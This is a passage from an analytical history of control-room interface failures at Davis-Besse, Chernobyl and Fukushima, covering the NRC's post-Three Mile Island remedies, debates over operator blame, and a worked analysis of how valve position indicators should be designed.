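The plant had a safety parameter display, a screen that gathered the few variables showing whether the reactor was safe. Both of its channels were out of service that night. They failed so often that operators did not depend on them, and NRC rules did not require the plant to keep them working.

The display mattered for one decision, whether to hold the relief valve open and pump water through the reactor itself. The emergency procedure called for this last resort if both steam generators ran dry. A generator counted as dry when its pressure was below 960 pounds per square inch and falling, or its level was under 8 inches. The control room had no chart of the pressure over time, and the level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, which made it too coarse for reading 8 inches. Both generators met the definition by 1:48:51, but none of the operators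 was fully aware of it.

The shift supervisor had other reasons to wait. The last resort would have released radioactive water inside the containment building and kept the plant shut for days, and he expected the feedwater back at any moment. He also told investigators that he wanted to wait until the procedure required it. With a working display he might therefore have acted, but less than three minutes before the start-up pump made the last resort unnecessary. The dead display reduced the margin for error but did not affect the outcome. A Babcock & Wilcox analysis, using cautious assumptions, estimated that the core would start to be uncovered about 37 minutes after a complete loss of feedwater if nobody intervened.

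The relief valve also stuck open for a time. Six years after Three Mile Island, the lights beside its switch still showed only the command signal. The plant had added an acoustic monitor, which gave an effect signal by detecting flow in the discharge pipe, but had put it on a panel about 7 feet (2 metres) to the operator's left. He could have seen its red and green lights by turning his head, or read its meters by walking over, but he did neither. He looked at the pressurizer level, which seemed steady, and concluded from his simulator training that the valve had closed.

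Even so, he began closing the block valve 24 seconds after the relief valve opened, as a precaution against the falling pressure. NRC's *Issue 125*, a later record of follow-up work, says that the valve's slow closing aggravated the recovery. The investigators nevertheless judged that the position display had made little difference, since the operator took the right action without it. Two minutes later, after the relief valve had closed by itself, he reopened the block valve, again without checking the monitor. Operators can evidently keep relying on the old light even after a plant responds to an accident by installing the missing sensor.

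### Chernobyl, 1986: a number the crew could not see

Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a large graphite reactor in which water boils as it passes through tubes in the core. By the early hours of 26 April 1986, the reactor was in a state where extra steam sped up the chain reaction, which produced more heat and more steam. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, were supposed to slow the reaction.

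The operators had a measure of how much the rods were restraining the reaction, called the operating reactivity margin. It expresses the absorbing effect of all the rods in the core as a number of standard rods, so several partly inserted rods may count as one. A low number means the operators have withdrawn most of the rods. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the plant's rules required the operators to get the chief engineer's permission to continue below 26 rods, and to shut the reactor down below 15.

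*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, describes how the crew obtained this number. A computer about 50 metres from the control console collected data from some 4,000 points and took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin. No alarm sounded when the margin fell too low, and no automatic shutdown followed. The computer also became unreliable during the test that ended in the accident. Nuclear Engineering International gives a later estimate of eight rods at 1:22:30 a.m., about half a minute before the test began, and says that the operators could not have known this figure.

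The crew also could not see how power was distributed inside the core. At low power they had to rely mainly on detectors outside the core, which were all at mid-height and could not show differences in power between the top and bottom. Just before the accident, the chain reactions in the upper and lower halves were proceeding almost independently. An operator in these conditions might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, guided largely by experience.

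After the accident, the Soviet authorities introduced a numerical display of the margin in RBMK control rooms, had the computer recalculate it every five minutes, and raised the minimum to 30 rods. Whether such a display would have saved Unit 4 depends on when the crew would have acted on it. The margin had been below the limit for several hours on 25 April and was again by 1:00 a.m. on the 26th. The IAEA group thought the operators probably knew it was shrinking, even if they did not know its value. The operators regarded the limit as an aid to keeping the power evenly distributed, and did not know that a low margin made the reactor less stable.

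The operators also did not know that shutting down the reactor could be dangerous. A fully withdrawn rod left a length of graphite in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water below it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up when the rod moved down and the graphite pushed this water out. Full insertion took 18 seconds. According to a Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA published alongside its own, the rods slowed the reaction only weakly in the first six seconds when the margin was about 15. At a margin of seven, they accelerated it for the first eight seconds.

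Promptly displaying the margin of eight rods at 1:22:30 might therefore not have helped. The rules called for a shutdown, and inserting the rods was probably a decisive step in destroying the reactor. The display would have helped only if it had led the crew to stop much earlier, while the rods could still shut the reactor down safely. The number was also an incomplete guide, because the same margin could be safe or unsafe depending on where the rods were.

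### Chernobyl: design and broken rules

Soviet experts told the IAEA in 1986 that the Chernobyl accident came from an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff, and the agency's first report largely accepted this. The sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted in *Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological Systems' Accidents* (Meshkati, 1991), argued that such verdicts appeal because blaming a design leads to expensive changes and blaming managers threatens those in charge, while blaming operators calls only for better training.

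The revised report withdrew several of the charges. For example, no rule had forbidden continuous operation below 700 megawatts of heat, and the chief engineer had authorised the staff to disconnect the emergency cooling for the test. The advisory group put more weight on the physics of the reactor, the design of the rods and how the plant presented safety information. The Soviet commission found that the lack of alarms for the margin violated the country's design rules.

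Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior officer on duty that night, blamed the design entirely. His *How it was* (Dyatlov, 1991) argues that the operators had been unfairly singled out. He had served four years in prison over the accident and had an obvious interest in the question. The IAEA group did not go so far. When the crew could not reach the planned 700 megawatts, they changed the test conditions on the spot and went ahead at 200. The group considered this deliberate departure the crew's most reprehensible act, and they would not have needed an indicator to avoid it.

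The design still seems the larger cause. Engineers had discovered the effect of the rods at another RBMK plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The chief designer circulated the finding and promised changes, but made none. The advisory group pointed out that a failed pump or a ruptured fuel tube could have started much the same accident. Even with a perfect display of the margin, the crew would have been running a reactor in which an ordinary equipment failure could cause a surge of power.

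### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake shut down the running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment. Unit 1 lost its batteries as well as its main power, and nearly all the indicators in its control room went dark.

The crew most needed to know whether the isolation condenser was working. Steam from the reactor rises into the condenser's tubes, which sit in a tank of water, then condenses and flows back by gravity. The condenser needs no pump, but its valves must be open. The operators had been opening and closing one valve by hand to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and after the lights failed they could not tell which position they had left it in. When the control circuit lost power, it also sent the valves a command to close, as it would if a pipe had broken. The Japanese government's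 investigation committee concluded that the condenser provided almost no cooling after the tsunami.

At 18:18 some battery power returned, and lights showed that two of the valves were closed. An operator opened them. Staff saw steam above the building, but it soon stopped, and the crew feared the condenser's tank had run dry. At 18:25 they closed one of the valves again. An inspection months later found the tank about two-thirds full. Nobody on the shift had run the condenser before that day. The managers in the site's emergency centre continued to believe it was cooling the reactor.

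The water-level gauge had started working again at 16:42 for about a quarter of an hour and showed the level falling. Engineers in the emergency centre worked out that the water would reach the top of the fuel in about an hour, but nobody concluded from this that the condenser had stopped. At 21:19, workers powered the gauge from temporary batteries and read a level 200 millimetres above the fuel. But the plant's owner, TEPCO, later calculated that the water had fallen below the top of the fuel about three hours after the earthquake, well before 18:30.

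The gauge worked on the same principle as the one on the pressurizer at Three Mile Island, by comparing the water in the vessel with a reference column of height D. Some investigators of the 1979 accident had suspected that water boiled out of that column, and Anderson ruled it out. At Fukushima it did happen. If only a height h of water remains in the column and steam fills the rest, the gauge reads too high by

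(D − h)·(ρr − ρg) / (ρf − ρg),

where ρr, ρf and ρg are again the densities of the reference water, the water in the vessel and the steam. The reference water is usually at least as dense as the water in the vessel, so every metre lost from the column adds a metre or more to the reading. Once the water in the vessel drops below the gauge's lower connection, the reading no longer follows it at all. When workers recalibrated the gauge in May, it showed the water more than 5 metres below the top of the fuel.

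The false reading reassured people that evening, but it came too late to change what happened to the core. By TEPCO's calculation, fuel damage had begun before 19:00. The dark indicators in the first hours did more harm, because they hid the state of the condenser while the core was still under water. Even then, the crew had no power to move the motor-driven valves from the control room, and some of the valves were inside the containment. The fire pumps could not inject against the high pressure in the reactor, and lowering that pressure required power for the relief valves. Correct information might have led managers to send for batteries and fire engines sooner, but they probably could not have had water flowing in time, since fire engines began injecting only at about 4:00 the next morning.

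### Which accidents a better interface would have prevented

A better interface would probably not have prevented the accidents at Chernobyl or Fukushima Unit 1. Preventing them would have required a different reactor design or a crew that abandoned the test early at Chernobyl, and electrical equipment that survived the flood at Fukushima. At Davis-Besse, better displays and controls would probably have shortened the leak in 1977 and prevented the operator's slip in 1985, but they would probably not have prevented the equipment failures that began each event.

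| Event | Did the plant measure what the crew needed? | Did the interface show it usably? | Would a right reading have changed the action in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | Pressure and level, but not flow through the relief valve | Only in part | Probably, though the leak did little harm |
| Davis-Besse, 1985 | Yes | No: confusing buttons, a dead safety display and a monitor out of reading range | Clear labels would probably have prevented the slip; the pumps might still have failed |
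| Chernobyl, 1986 | The margin, slowly; the distribution of power, poorly | No | Only if the crew had stopped well before the test |
| Fukushima Unit 1, 2011 | Yes, until the power failed | No: dark indicators, then a false water level | Probably not |

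## Choosing what to change after an accident: the interface, the operators or the organisation

After an accident, a regulator usually has to choose remedies before investigators have agreed on the causes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission formed its Lessons Learned Task Force in May 1979, about two months after the accident at Three Mile Island. *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* (1979) appeared in July, three months before the Kemeny Commission reported, and contained 23 requirements for the 70 or so American plants then running and for others under construction. The task force looked for measures that would add substantial protection and that later inquiries were unlikely to overturn. Its members voted on each item and, with one exception, put forward only those that won a two-thirds majority.

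The task force wrote that the interface in some control rooms "needs significant improvement", but its requirements also covered training, management and automatic equipment. Within a few years, though, redesigning control rooms had become one of the main American safety measures, partly because of what the alternatives would have cost and who would have paid for them.

### Five possible remedies

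There is a strong case for retraining operators. Retraining can reach operators in plants of any design, and the crew at Three Mile Island could have saved the core with their existing panels if they had left the injection running. The task force asked utilities for new analysis, procedures and training on small leaks and on recognising a core that was losing its cooling.

The case for disciplining or replacing individuals is weaker. Malone and colleagues found that the shift supervisor on duty had scored highest of the plant's operators in the 1978–79 requalification examination. Both control-room operators whose scores were available were in the upper half. The training programme complied fully with the government's standards, so enforcing them more strictly would have changed little.

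The task force wanted to discipline companies for the most serious human errors. In 1978, human error accounted for 18 percent of the incidents that plants had to report, and licensed operators made a third of those errors. About 30 of some 3,000 reports involved the complete loss of a safety function through human error, as when closed valves blocked the emergency feedwater at Three Mile Island. Companies normally corrected such an error, reported it and carried on. Under the proposed rule, they would have to shut the reactor down within eight hours, and a senior executive would have to explain the corrective action at a public meeting before the NRC allowed a restart. The task force preferred this to fines, which took time and tended to make the NRC responsible for finding errors. It also rejected closer inspection, because increasingly detailed reviews had not prevented these errors.

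Management changes could address problems that neither a panel nor an individual operator could fix. The task force asked for a signed checklist at each change of shift, which might have revealed the closed valves. It also wanted every plant to have a technical adviser on shift with a degree in science or engineering and training in accident analysis. Support staff had crowded into the control room during the accident, so it asked plants to restrict access and give them a separate place to report.

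Automation can act before a crew has worked out what is happening, but it does not remove the operators' influence. The task force required automatic starting of auxiliary feedwater at plants designed by Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering, while keeping a manual control. Licensing reviewers gave no credit for anything operators did in the first 10 or 20 minutes of an accident, so any action needed in that time had to be automatic. The task force called this rule misleading, because operators could still intervene. At Three Mile Island, Frederick had cut back the automatic injection within five minutes.

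A different reactor design could remove a hazard that no display or training can. Chernobyl's control rods are the clearest example of such a hazard. The task force did not propose a different design for American plants, because it considered their basic approach sound. Those plants use several independent barriers and safety systems so that one failure does not release radioactivity.

| Remedy | Example | Speed and cost | Who bears the burden |
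|---|---|---|---|
| Training and discipline | Practice with small leaks; shutdown after a serious human error | Months for new procedures; heavy losses in any shutdown | Operators, and the utility during a shutdown |
| Panels and displays | A position or flow signal for the relief valve | January 1980 for the valve signal, a year later for more complex instruments | The utility, plus operators who must learn the new layout |
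| Management | A technical adviser on each shift | Quick to order, but a permanent salary | Managers and the utility |
| Automation | Automatic start of auxiliary feedwater | January 1980 for a basic version, a year later for one of safety quality | The utility, plus operators who must supervise it |
| A different reactor | Replacing existing plants | Many years, and the loss of the original investment | Owners and their customers |

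The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Task I.D*, a record of the later work on control rooms, gives a staff estimate of $644,500 per plant to install a system showing which safety equipment was out of service. Elsewhere, NRC staff assumed that replacement electricity cost $300,000 for each day a plant stood idle. The system would therefore have cost about as much as a two-day shutdown, whereas a year-long shutdown would have cost more than $100 million.

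Utilities could also add indicators to existing plants, and designers had shown that they could build a better control room than Three Mile Island's with the technology of the time. Malone and colleagues compared Three Mile Island with Calvert Cliffs Unit 1 and Oconee Unit 3, which dated from about the same time. The designers of those two rooms had paid more attention to operators' work, and sent some information to computer screens or printouts instead of giving every item its own display on the main panels. Operators there appeared to have substantially less to scan. The comparison does not show that they made fewer mistakes, and Calvert Cliffs had the mirror-image boards that reviewers had criticised elsewhere.

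### From recommendations to requirements

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent licensees a letter setting out requirements drawn mainly from the task force's July recommendations. Plants had until 1 January 1980 to provide a direct signal of relief-valve position or flow, and a meter showing how far the coolant was from boiling. They had another year to install any new instruments for detecting inadequate core cooling. The Commission's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979), issued in October, covered basic safety policy, with proposals for plant design, operations and the regulatory process.

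By then the NRC had several overlapping sets of recommendations, which it brought together in its 1980 action plan, NUREG-0660. It also issued a companion volume of tables that matched the plan against the recommendations of the Kemeny Commission, President Carter's response to them, the agency's own special inquiry and the task force's two reports. Readers could use the tables to check how the agency had dealt with each recommendation.

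Later in 1980, the NRC selected which items from the action plan it would enforce and clarified them in NUREG-0737. For control rooms, the two main requirements were a detailed review of the existing design and a safety parameter display. NUREG-0737 also required pressurized-water plants to develop and install a system for detecting the level of liquid in the reactor. Three Mile Island had lacked such a system.

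Plants then had to coordinate the control-room review, the new safety display, accident instruments and emergency procedures. A utility that installed a display before reviewing its panels might have to move it later. At the end of 1982 the NRC issued Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737, which reduced a wide range of documents to basic requirements. The NRC described these in general terms and let each utility negotiate a schedule, but told utilities not to delay the safety display while they finished other work. This flexibility suited plants with very different control rooms, but it also allowed poor designs. NRC staff later examined the displays at 57 reactors and found that a large percentage did not meet the requirements.

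The NRC dropped other items or left them to existing programmes. It decided against a separate design standard because reviewers were already using its guidelines, NUREG-0700, as a standard in practice. Essex, the firm that had criticised the Three Mile Island control room, helped to develop the review method. Its staff wrote the *Human Engineering Guide to Control Room Evaluation* (Mallory, Fleger and colleagues, 1980) for the agency.

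### What a better display was worth

The NRC's decision on the equipment-status system illustrates how hard it was to value an interface. Staff assumed that the system would reduce operator error by 2 percent on average, with a modest but significant effect at some plants and none at others. They used a risk model to convert this into a reduction in radiation dose, measured in man-rem, the sum of the doses to everyone exposed. The result was 5.9 man-rem a year for each pressurized-water reactor and 7.1 for each boiling-water reactor. For 47 reactors of the first type with 28 years left to run, and 24 of the second with 25 years left, the total was

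47 × 28 × 5.9 + 24 × 25 × 7.1 ≈ 12,000 man-rem.

Industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would together spend $48.6 million, or about $4,000 for each man-rem of radiation dose avoided. The NRC gave the idea medium priority and closed it without new requirements.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumed 2 percent. If the true figure were 1 percent, the cost of each man-rem avoided would roughly double. The staff acknowledged that the effect could vary widely, and they had no measurements of crews using the system.

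The staff made a similar calculation for a computer system that would detect developing faults and suggest a response. It would cost about $360 million across the industry and avoid 53,000 man-rem, at nearly $7,000 for each man-rem. As a safety measure alone, it looked less efficient than the status indicators. But the staff expected it to prevent some shutdowns and save $870 million in replacement electricity, more than twice its cost. A utility could therefore have a good commercial reason to buy an aid that a regulator would find hard to justify on safety grounds.

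### Human error or design error?

In arguing for its shutdown rule, the task force wrote that utilities generally could not correct a design error without shutting the plant down and redesigning the equipment, but that human errors were "usually amenable to prompt and specific correction". For example, somebody who finds a valve closed by mistake can open it.

Malone and colleagues objected that many apparent human errors result from design faults, which nobody can correct promptly. They wanted the NRC to distinguish errors caused by an operator's own condition or ability from errors caused by the panels, procedures or training. They also cited a November 1979 memorandum in which M. I. Cotton criticised another NRC investigation of the accident on similar grounds. Cotton argued that investigators should not call an action "operator error" without finding out whether poor control-room engineering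 had led the operator to take it.

The objection is sound, although Malone and colleagues quoted the passage selectively. They left out a sentence explaining that plants could not continue to operate after a design error of this severity. The task force argued that companies had been treated too leniently after human errors because the immediate repair was so easy. Its rule would have required them to find the cause and prevent a recurrence. The task force also included the operator's interface among the things that had to work for a safety system to count as operable.

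The operator's mistake at Davis-Besse in 1985, pressing the wrong buttons, fits both views. The shift supervisor corrected the mistake quickly, as the task force would have expected, but changing the buttons that had made it likely would take far longer. A company that investigated only the operator's action could truthfully report that it had corrected the error, even though the next operator would have to use the same buttons.

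### Perrow on why bad panels get built

In *The Organizational Context of Human Factors*, Perrow (1982) looked to incentives inside companies and the armed forces to explain why competent engineers kept producing such basic design faults. Design engineers seldom have to operate what they build, and may never hear how it performed. The operators bear the consequences, but others tend to dismiss their complaints as self-serving. Senior managers hear little about the problem and have more to gain from low purchase costs or impressive performance.

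Human-factors engineers were poorly placed to change this. Perrow estimated that the United States had considerably fewer than 10,000 of them. They usually worked in small groups with little money of their own, and design engineers regarded their evidence as soft. He was told that a specialist at Boeing had objected that the knobs on a new radio receiver were too hard to turn. The designers rejected his judgement and then test results showing that only the stronger half of men and the strongest quarter of women could turn them. They gave way after the specialist measured the knobs on three earlier Boeing aircraft and formally presented the comparison. By then the company had ordered the equipment, and changing it would cost an estimated half a million dollars.

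Perrow expected managers to get better designs if they changed the rewards. They could require a human-factors engineer to approve relevant designs, seat these specialists near the designers, and send operators a short anonymous questionnaire about new equipment. He thought the aviation industry already took more care because passengers and airlines could choose other aircraft, outsiders investigated crashes, and pilots had a strong union. Nuclear plant operators had lower status than pilots and less influence over design.

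Perrow admitted that most of his account of designers and their managers was conjecture, without systematic evidence or even good case studies. But it fits the history of American control rooms, where EPRI's reviewers had reported serious faults in 1976 and operators at Three Mile Island had complained to no effect. He also said that the basic design of panels was "more urgent" than any of his organisational concerns and would bring a greater return. This is consistent with his explanation, because correcting a confusing panel helps the people who use it now, while changing designers' incentives affects later panels.

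### The criticism of 1988

Nine years after the accident, a panel of the National Academies argued that the industry and the NRC had stopped learning too soon. The panel thought it natural that they had looked first at the interface, since human-factors engineering had begun with displays and controls. It also credited them with improving training, simulators, procedures and instruments, and with hiring human-factors specialists. But it thought they had come to apply "purely technical solutions to human problems", as might be expected in a profession dominated by engineers.

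The panel drew on the scholar Lanir's distinction between situational and fundamental surprises. After a situational surprise, people can work out a response from what they already know. A fundamental surprise shows that their basic beliefs were wrong, so they have to build new knowledge in stages, and they can stop too early if they mistake a partial answer for a complete one. The panel thought Three Mile Island should have taught the industry that a plant is part of a larger system of people, companies and regulators, whose interactions nobody yet understood well. Instead, the industry had treated the accident as a situational surprise and more equipment as a sufficient response.

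To show what this left out, the panel imagined a crew facing a sudden burst of alarms. Legible displays would help them, but fatigue from badly planned shifts would slow them. Managers who punished trivial dress-code breaches might have made operators less willing to speak up. If maintenance was poor, the crew would have learned to distrust their instruments. The panel also warned that a sound technical improvement could fail if management or regulation prevented people from using it properly.

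The safety display at Davis-Besse was not working in 1985, which supports that warning. It had evidently been easier to install the equipment than to make someone responsible for maintaining it.

However, the panel goes too far in describing the response as purely technical, because the 1979 task force had asked for clearer command, better handovers and public accountability for senior executives. The panel had a mandate to advise the NRC on research and recommended a broader programme, but it did not measure how much the organisational changes would improve safety. Its case is strongest as an argument for changing more than the interface, and it agreed that a properly designed interface was critical to safety.

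### Normal accidents

In 1982 Perrow also made a more radical suggestion, that perhaps people should not build systems they cannot make safe. He developed the argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Some systems have so many hidden connections that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, a property he called interactive complexity. Some are also tightly coupled, meaning that each event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack for recovery. Perrow argued that an occasional serious accident is inevitable in a system with both properties, however careful the staff. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more connections.

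On this view, better management cannot solve the problem either. Operators need freedom to improvise when failures combine unexpectedly, but tightly coupled systems need strict central control so that everyone responds quickly and in the same way. An organisation cannot fully provide both. Perrow judged that nuclear plants were tightly coupled and prone to unexpected combinations of failures, and he concluded that society should abandon nuclear power. In his view, redesigning control rooms would at best make the accidents less frequent.

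The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins replied to Perrow in a 2001 article, *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* He argued that it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because management failures explained it, especially the failure to pass on and act on information. The unheeded warnings after the 1977 Davis-Besse event support his argument. The Kemeny Commission did call such an accident eventually inevitable, but only given the deficiencies it had listed, most of which were correctable.

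A defender of Perrow could answer that large organisations routinely lose warnings. That is plausible, but it places the cause in the conduct of organisations rather than the structure of the reactor, so abandoning the technology becomes only one of several possible remedies. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because a long period without an accident can mean that the precautions work or that the accident has not happened yet. Regulators can still use the theory as a reason to ask whether a new safety device adds connections that operators will not understand. The automatic system at Davis-Besse that shut off feedwater after one wrong button-press had such a connection.

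### Blame and the moral crumple zone

The choice of remedy also affects who has to answer for the accident. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), who studied accidents in medicine, aviation and other fields, argued in *Behind Human Error* that attributing an accident to somebody's error is a social and psychological process, not an objective finding. If investigators blame the design, owners may have to alter equipment in which they have invested heavily. If investigators blame the organisation, hundreds of workers and managers may find their jobs redefined. Courts can also use either conclusion to decide who pays for the damage. Woods and colleagues applied their argument to researchers too, who have their own aims and are trying to bring about change.

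After an accident, the blame often falls on a human operator who had limited control over an automated system, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after the airspeed readings failed and left the pilots to fly by hand.

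Elish's concept is compatible with holding operators responsible for some decisions. The Chernobyl crew themselves decided to go ahead with their test at low power. How much blame an operator deserves depends on what he could know, what he had the authority and equipment to do, and how much time he had. At Three Mile Island the crew had a working block valve and plenty of time to close it, but the indicator light and their training had given them good reason to think they did not need to.

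A new display can make it easier to blame an operator unfairly. After Davis-Besse installed its acoustic monitor, an investigator could say that the operator in 1985 ignored correct information about the relief valve, even though the monitor was not beside the switch he was using. Unless designers put correct information where an operator will use it, a display gives the company evidence that it warned him but hardly improves his chance of controlling the plant.

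## Designing a status indicator that shows the real state

A designer can use three kinds of evidence to show operators whether a valve is open. A command signal shows what the controls told the valve to do. A position signal comes from a sensor on the valve and shows where its moving part is. An effect signal comes from a measurement of the process, such as the flow in the pipe beyond the valve, and shows whether the command had its intended result.

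At Three Mile Island, the crew's only light for the pressurizer's relief valve showed only the command sent to the valve. After such a valve opens, the crew must find out whether it has closed again, so that they can shut the block valve if it hasn't.

### Which fact to sense

The command signal is the cheapest of the three because it already exists in the electrical circuit that operates the valve, so the designer needs no sensor inside the containment building. It also helps operators trace faults, because they can check whether a command was sent to a valve that hasn't moved. But the signal is the same whether the valve moves or sticks.

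Before 1979, the engineering standard IEEE-279 required designers to feed automatic protection systems with direct measurements of the quantity of interest wherever practical, but this rule did not cover the operators' panel. The NRC's Lessons Learned Task Force cited the rule and observed that operators generally had only indirect indications of whether a relief or safety valve was open.

A position signal needs a sensor that responds to the valve's movement. *Position Indication Circuitry*, a training text, describes four types. A limit switch is a contact that the moving part trips at a set point in its travel, and a reed switch responds to a magnet. Both are on/off devices, suited to showing "open" and "closed". A potentiometer, whose electrical resistance changes with position, can also show points in between. So can a linear variable differential transformer, whose output changes as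 a metal core moves inside a set of coils.

The designer must also put the sensor on the right moving part. In a pilot-operated relief valve, a solenoid (an electromagnet) moves a small pilot valve, and steam pressure then moves the main valve. A sensor on the pilot valve would correctly report that valve's position but would not show whether the main valve, which holds back the steam, is open or closed.

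For an effect signal, the designer can measure the flow in the discharge pipe or detect it with an acoustic sensor. Temperature in the same pipe is a poorer choice, because a slight leak or slow cooling can explain a high reading, as both seemed to do at Three Mile Island. The task force added that when several valves discharge into one pipe, one open valve can raise the temperature reading for all of them.

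The best signal to display depends on what the operator has to decide. An acoustic sensor may not distinguish a relief valve that is slightly open from one that has closed but leaks badly. This hardly matters to the crew, because shutting the block valve stops the loss in both cases. The position of an emergency feedwater valve does not by itself show that water is reaching the steam generator, since the pump may have stopped or another valve in the line may be shut. A flow meter would show that water was not getting through, but the crew would then need position signals to find out which valve to open.

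Showing more than one signal lets operators check them against each other. If a valve has been ordered to close but its position sensor shows it open, it has probably stuck. If the sensor shows it closed, as ordered, but steam is still flowing, either the sensor is wrong or the steam is coming through another valve.

### The military standard's two rules

The Essex team's study of the control room at Three Mile Island cited MIL-STD-1472B, the US armed forces' standard for human engineering. The standard forbids using an unlit lamp to signify that an action is complete, and it requires displays to show the functional status of equipment, not only that somebody has operated a control. The relief-valve light broke both rules because it went dark to indicate closure and depended on the power to the solenoid rather than the valve's position.

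A status indicator should show the valve's actual position and make a dead bulb noticeable, but a design can do one without the other. A single lamp that runs off a position switch and goes out when the valve closes shows the real position, but a burned-out bulb looks exactly like a closed valve. If the panel instead has two lamps, one lit by an order to open and the other by an order to close, the crew would notice a dead bulb because one lamp should always be lit. But a valve that stuck open after an order to close would still appear closed.

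MIL-STD-1472B's general requirement for feedback was a single sentence: "Feedback on control response adequacy shall be provided." In *Recommended Modifications to MIL-STD-1472B*, a review for the US Army, Woodson and Coburn (1980) thought this too simple for what was perhaps the most important general requirement. They proposed feedback at three stages, so that the operator could tell that the control had moved, then that the system was responding, and finally that it had reached its new state. The designer could leave out the middle stage if the response took less than about two seconds and the function was not critical.

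For critical functions, Woodson and Coburn wanted stronger evidence while the system was responding. The designer could provide direct feedback from the driven mechanism, take readings from two points in the system, or use separate signals for "responding" and "not responding" so that one was always on. After the response, a warning should appear whenever the actual state differed from the state the operator had ordered. At Three Mile Island, such a warning would have come on within seconds of the valve sticking, provided that it compared the order with the valve's actual position.

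These were proposals for reviewers to criticise and were not part of the standard. Woodson and Coburn acknowledged that they based many of their additions on expert judgement because they lacked specific research data. The logic of the two original rules is easier to check, because a designer can list every combination of valve position and fault and work out what the lamps would show.

### One lamp or two

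The table compares a single lamp that shows the command sent to the valve, like the one at Three Mile Island, with a pair of lamps controlled by two position switches. In the second design, the OPEN lamp is lit whenever the valve is not fully closed, and the CLOSED lamp is lit whenever the valve is not fully open, so both are lit when the valve is partly open.

| Situation | Command lamp | What the operator would conclude | OPEN lamp | CLOSED lamp | What the operator would conclude |
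|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered open; fully open | Lit | Open: right | Lit | Dark | Open: right |
| Ordered closed; fully closed | Dark | Closed: right | Dark | Lit | Closed: right |
| Ordered closed; stuck fully open | Dark | Closed: wrong | Lit | Dark | Open: right |
| Ordered closed; stuck halfway | Dark | Closed: wrong | Lit | Lit | Partly open: right |
| Ordered open; has not moved | Lit | Open: wrong | Dark | Lit | Closed: right |
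| Ordered open; fully open; command or OPEN bulb dead | Dark | Closed: wrong | Dark | Dark | Indicator fault: right |
| Fully open; no power to the lamps | Dark | Closed: wrong | Dark | Dark | Indicator fault: right |
| Stuck halfway; OPEN bulb dead | Dark | Closed: wrong | Dark | Lit | Closed: wrong |

The command lamp misleads the operator in six of the eight situations. In five of those six, it makes an open or partly open valve look closed, which is the more dangerous mistake for a relief valve. The number of rows shows how many different faults produce the same dark lamp, not how often each situation occurs.

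The two-lamp design fails only in the last row, where two things have gone wrong. The designer could fix this by leaving both lamps dark while the valve is partway open, so that a dead OPEN bulb could never make a half-open valve appear closed. But two dark lamps could then mean either a half-open valve or a faulty indicator, and the operator would have to find out which. Alternatively, the designer could keep the first arrangement and add a button that lights every bulb, so that the crew can find dead ones at the start of each shift.

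A faulty switch can also make the indicator wrong. If one switch controls both lamps and jams in the "closed" position, the panel will show a normal "closed" indication even when the valve is wide open. If each end of the valve's travel has its own switch, a single jammed switch usually leaves both lamps lit or both dark when the valve is fully open or fully closed, so the operator can see that something needs checking.

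If a designer cannot prevent an indicator from failing, the failed indicator should at least not falsely show a safe state. *MIL-STD-1901A*, a later US military standard for munitions, applies this principle to displays that show whether a device is armed. A display that fails must not falsely read "non-armed". Similarly, a relief valve's indicator should not falsely read "closed" when it fails.

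### How much a position sensor tells the crew

Even a well-designed position indicator is sometimes wrong, so its value depends on how often it fails and how often the valve sticks. Suppose a relief valve sticks open 2 percent of the times it is commanded to close. A lamp that shows only the command goes dark whether or not the valve has stuck, so after looking at it the crew should still put the chance of an open valve at 2 percent.

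Now suppose a position sensor is wrong 1 percent of the time, in either direction. Over 10,000 closings, the average results would be as follows.

| | Sensor reads "closed" | Sensor reads "open" | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Valve has closed | 9,702 | 98 | 9,800 |
| Valve has stuck open | 2 | 198 | 200 |
| Total | 9,704 | 296 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,704 "closed" readings, only 2 are false. Of the 296 "open" readings, 198 are correct. If s is the chance that the valve sticks and e the chance that the sensor is wrong, the general formulas are

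P(open, given "closed") = s·e / [s·e + (1 − s)(1 − e)] = 0.0002 / 0.9704 ≈ 0.02%

P(open, given "open") = s(1 − e) / [s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e] = 0.0198 / 0.0296 ≈ 67%.

When the indicator reads "closed", the valve is therefore about a hundred times less likely to be open than when the command light signaled "closed". An "open" reading is wrong one time in three, but it still gives the crew enough reason to shut the block valve. If the reading was false, the path was already shut, and they can reopen the block valve later.

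The 1 percent figure is invented, but the 2 percent is close to the historical record. The NRC's task force knew of five failures to close in about 230 openings of relief valves at pressurized-water reactors, or 2.2 percent. It warned that its data were incomplete, and other counts are higher. Rosztoczy gave seven failures at Babcock & Wilcox plants alone before the accident, and the Kemeny Commission gave nine. The sensor would be just as useful if the true rate were 4 percent. The chance of an open valve would then be 0.04 percent after a "closed" reading and about 80 percent after an "open" reading.

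The timing of the reading matters more. The calculation applies just after the valve has opened, when a failure to close is fairly likely. Months after the valve last opened, the chance that it is open might be 1 in 10,000, and an "open" reading from the same sensor would be correct only about 1 percent of the time. Operators who find that most "open" readings in normal running are false may learn to dismiss them, even after the valve has actually opened.

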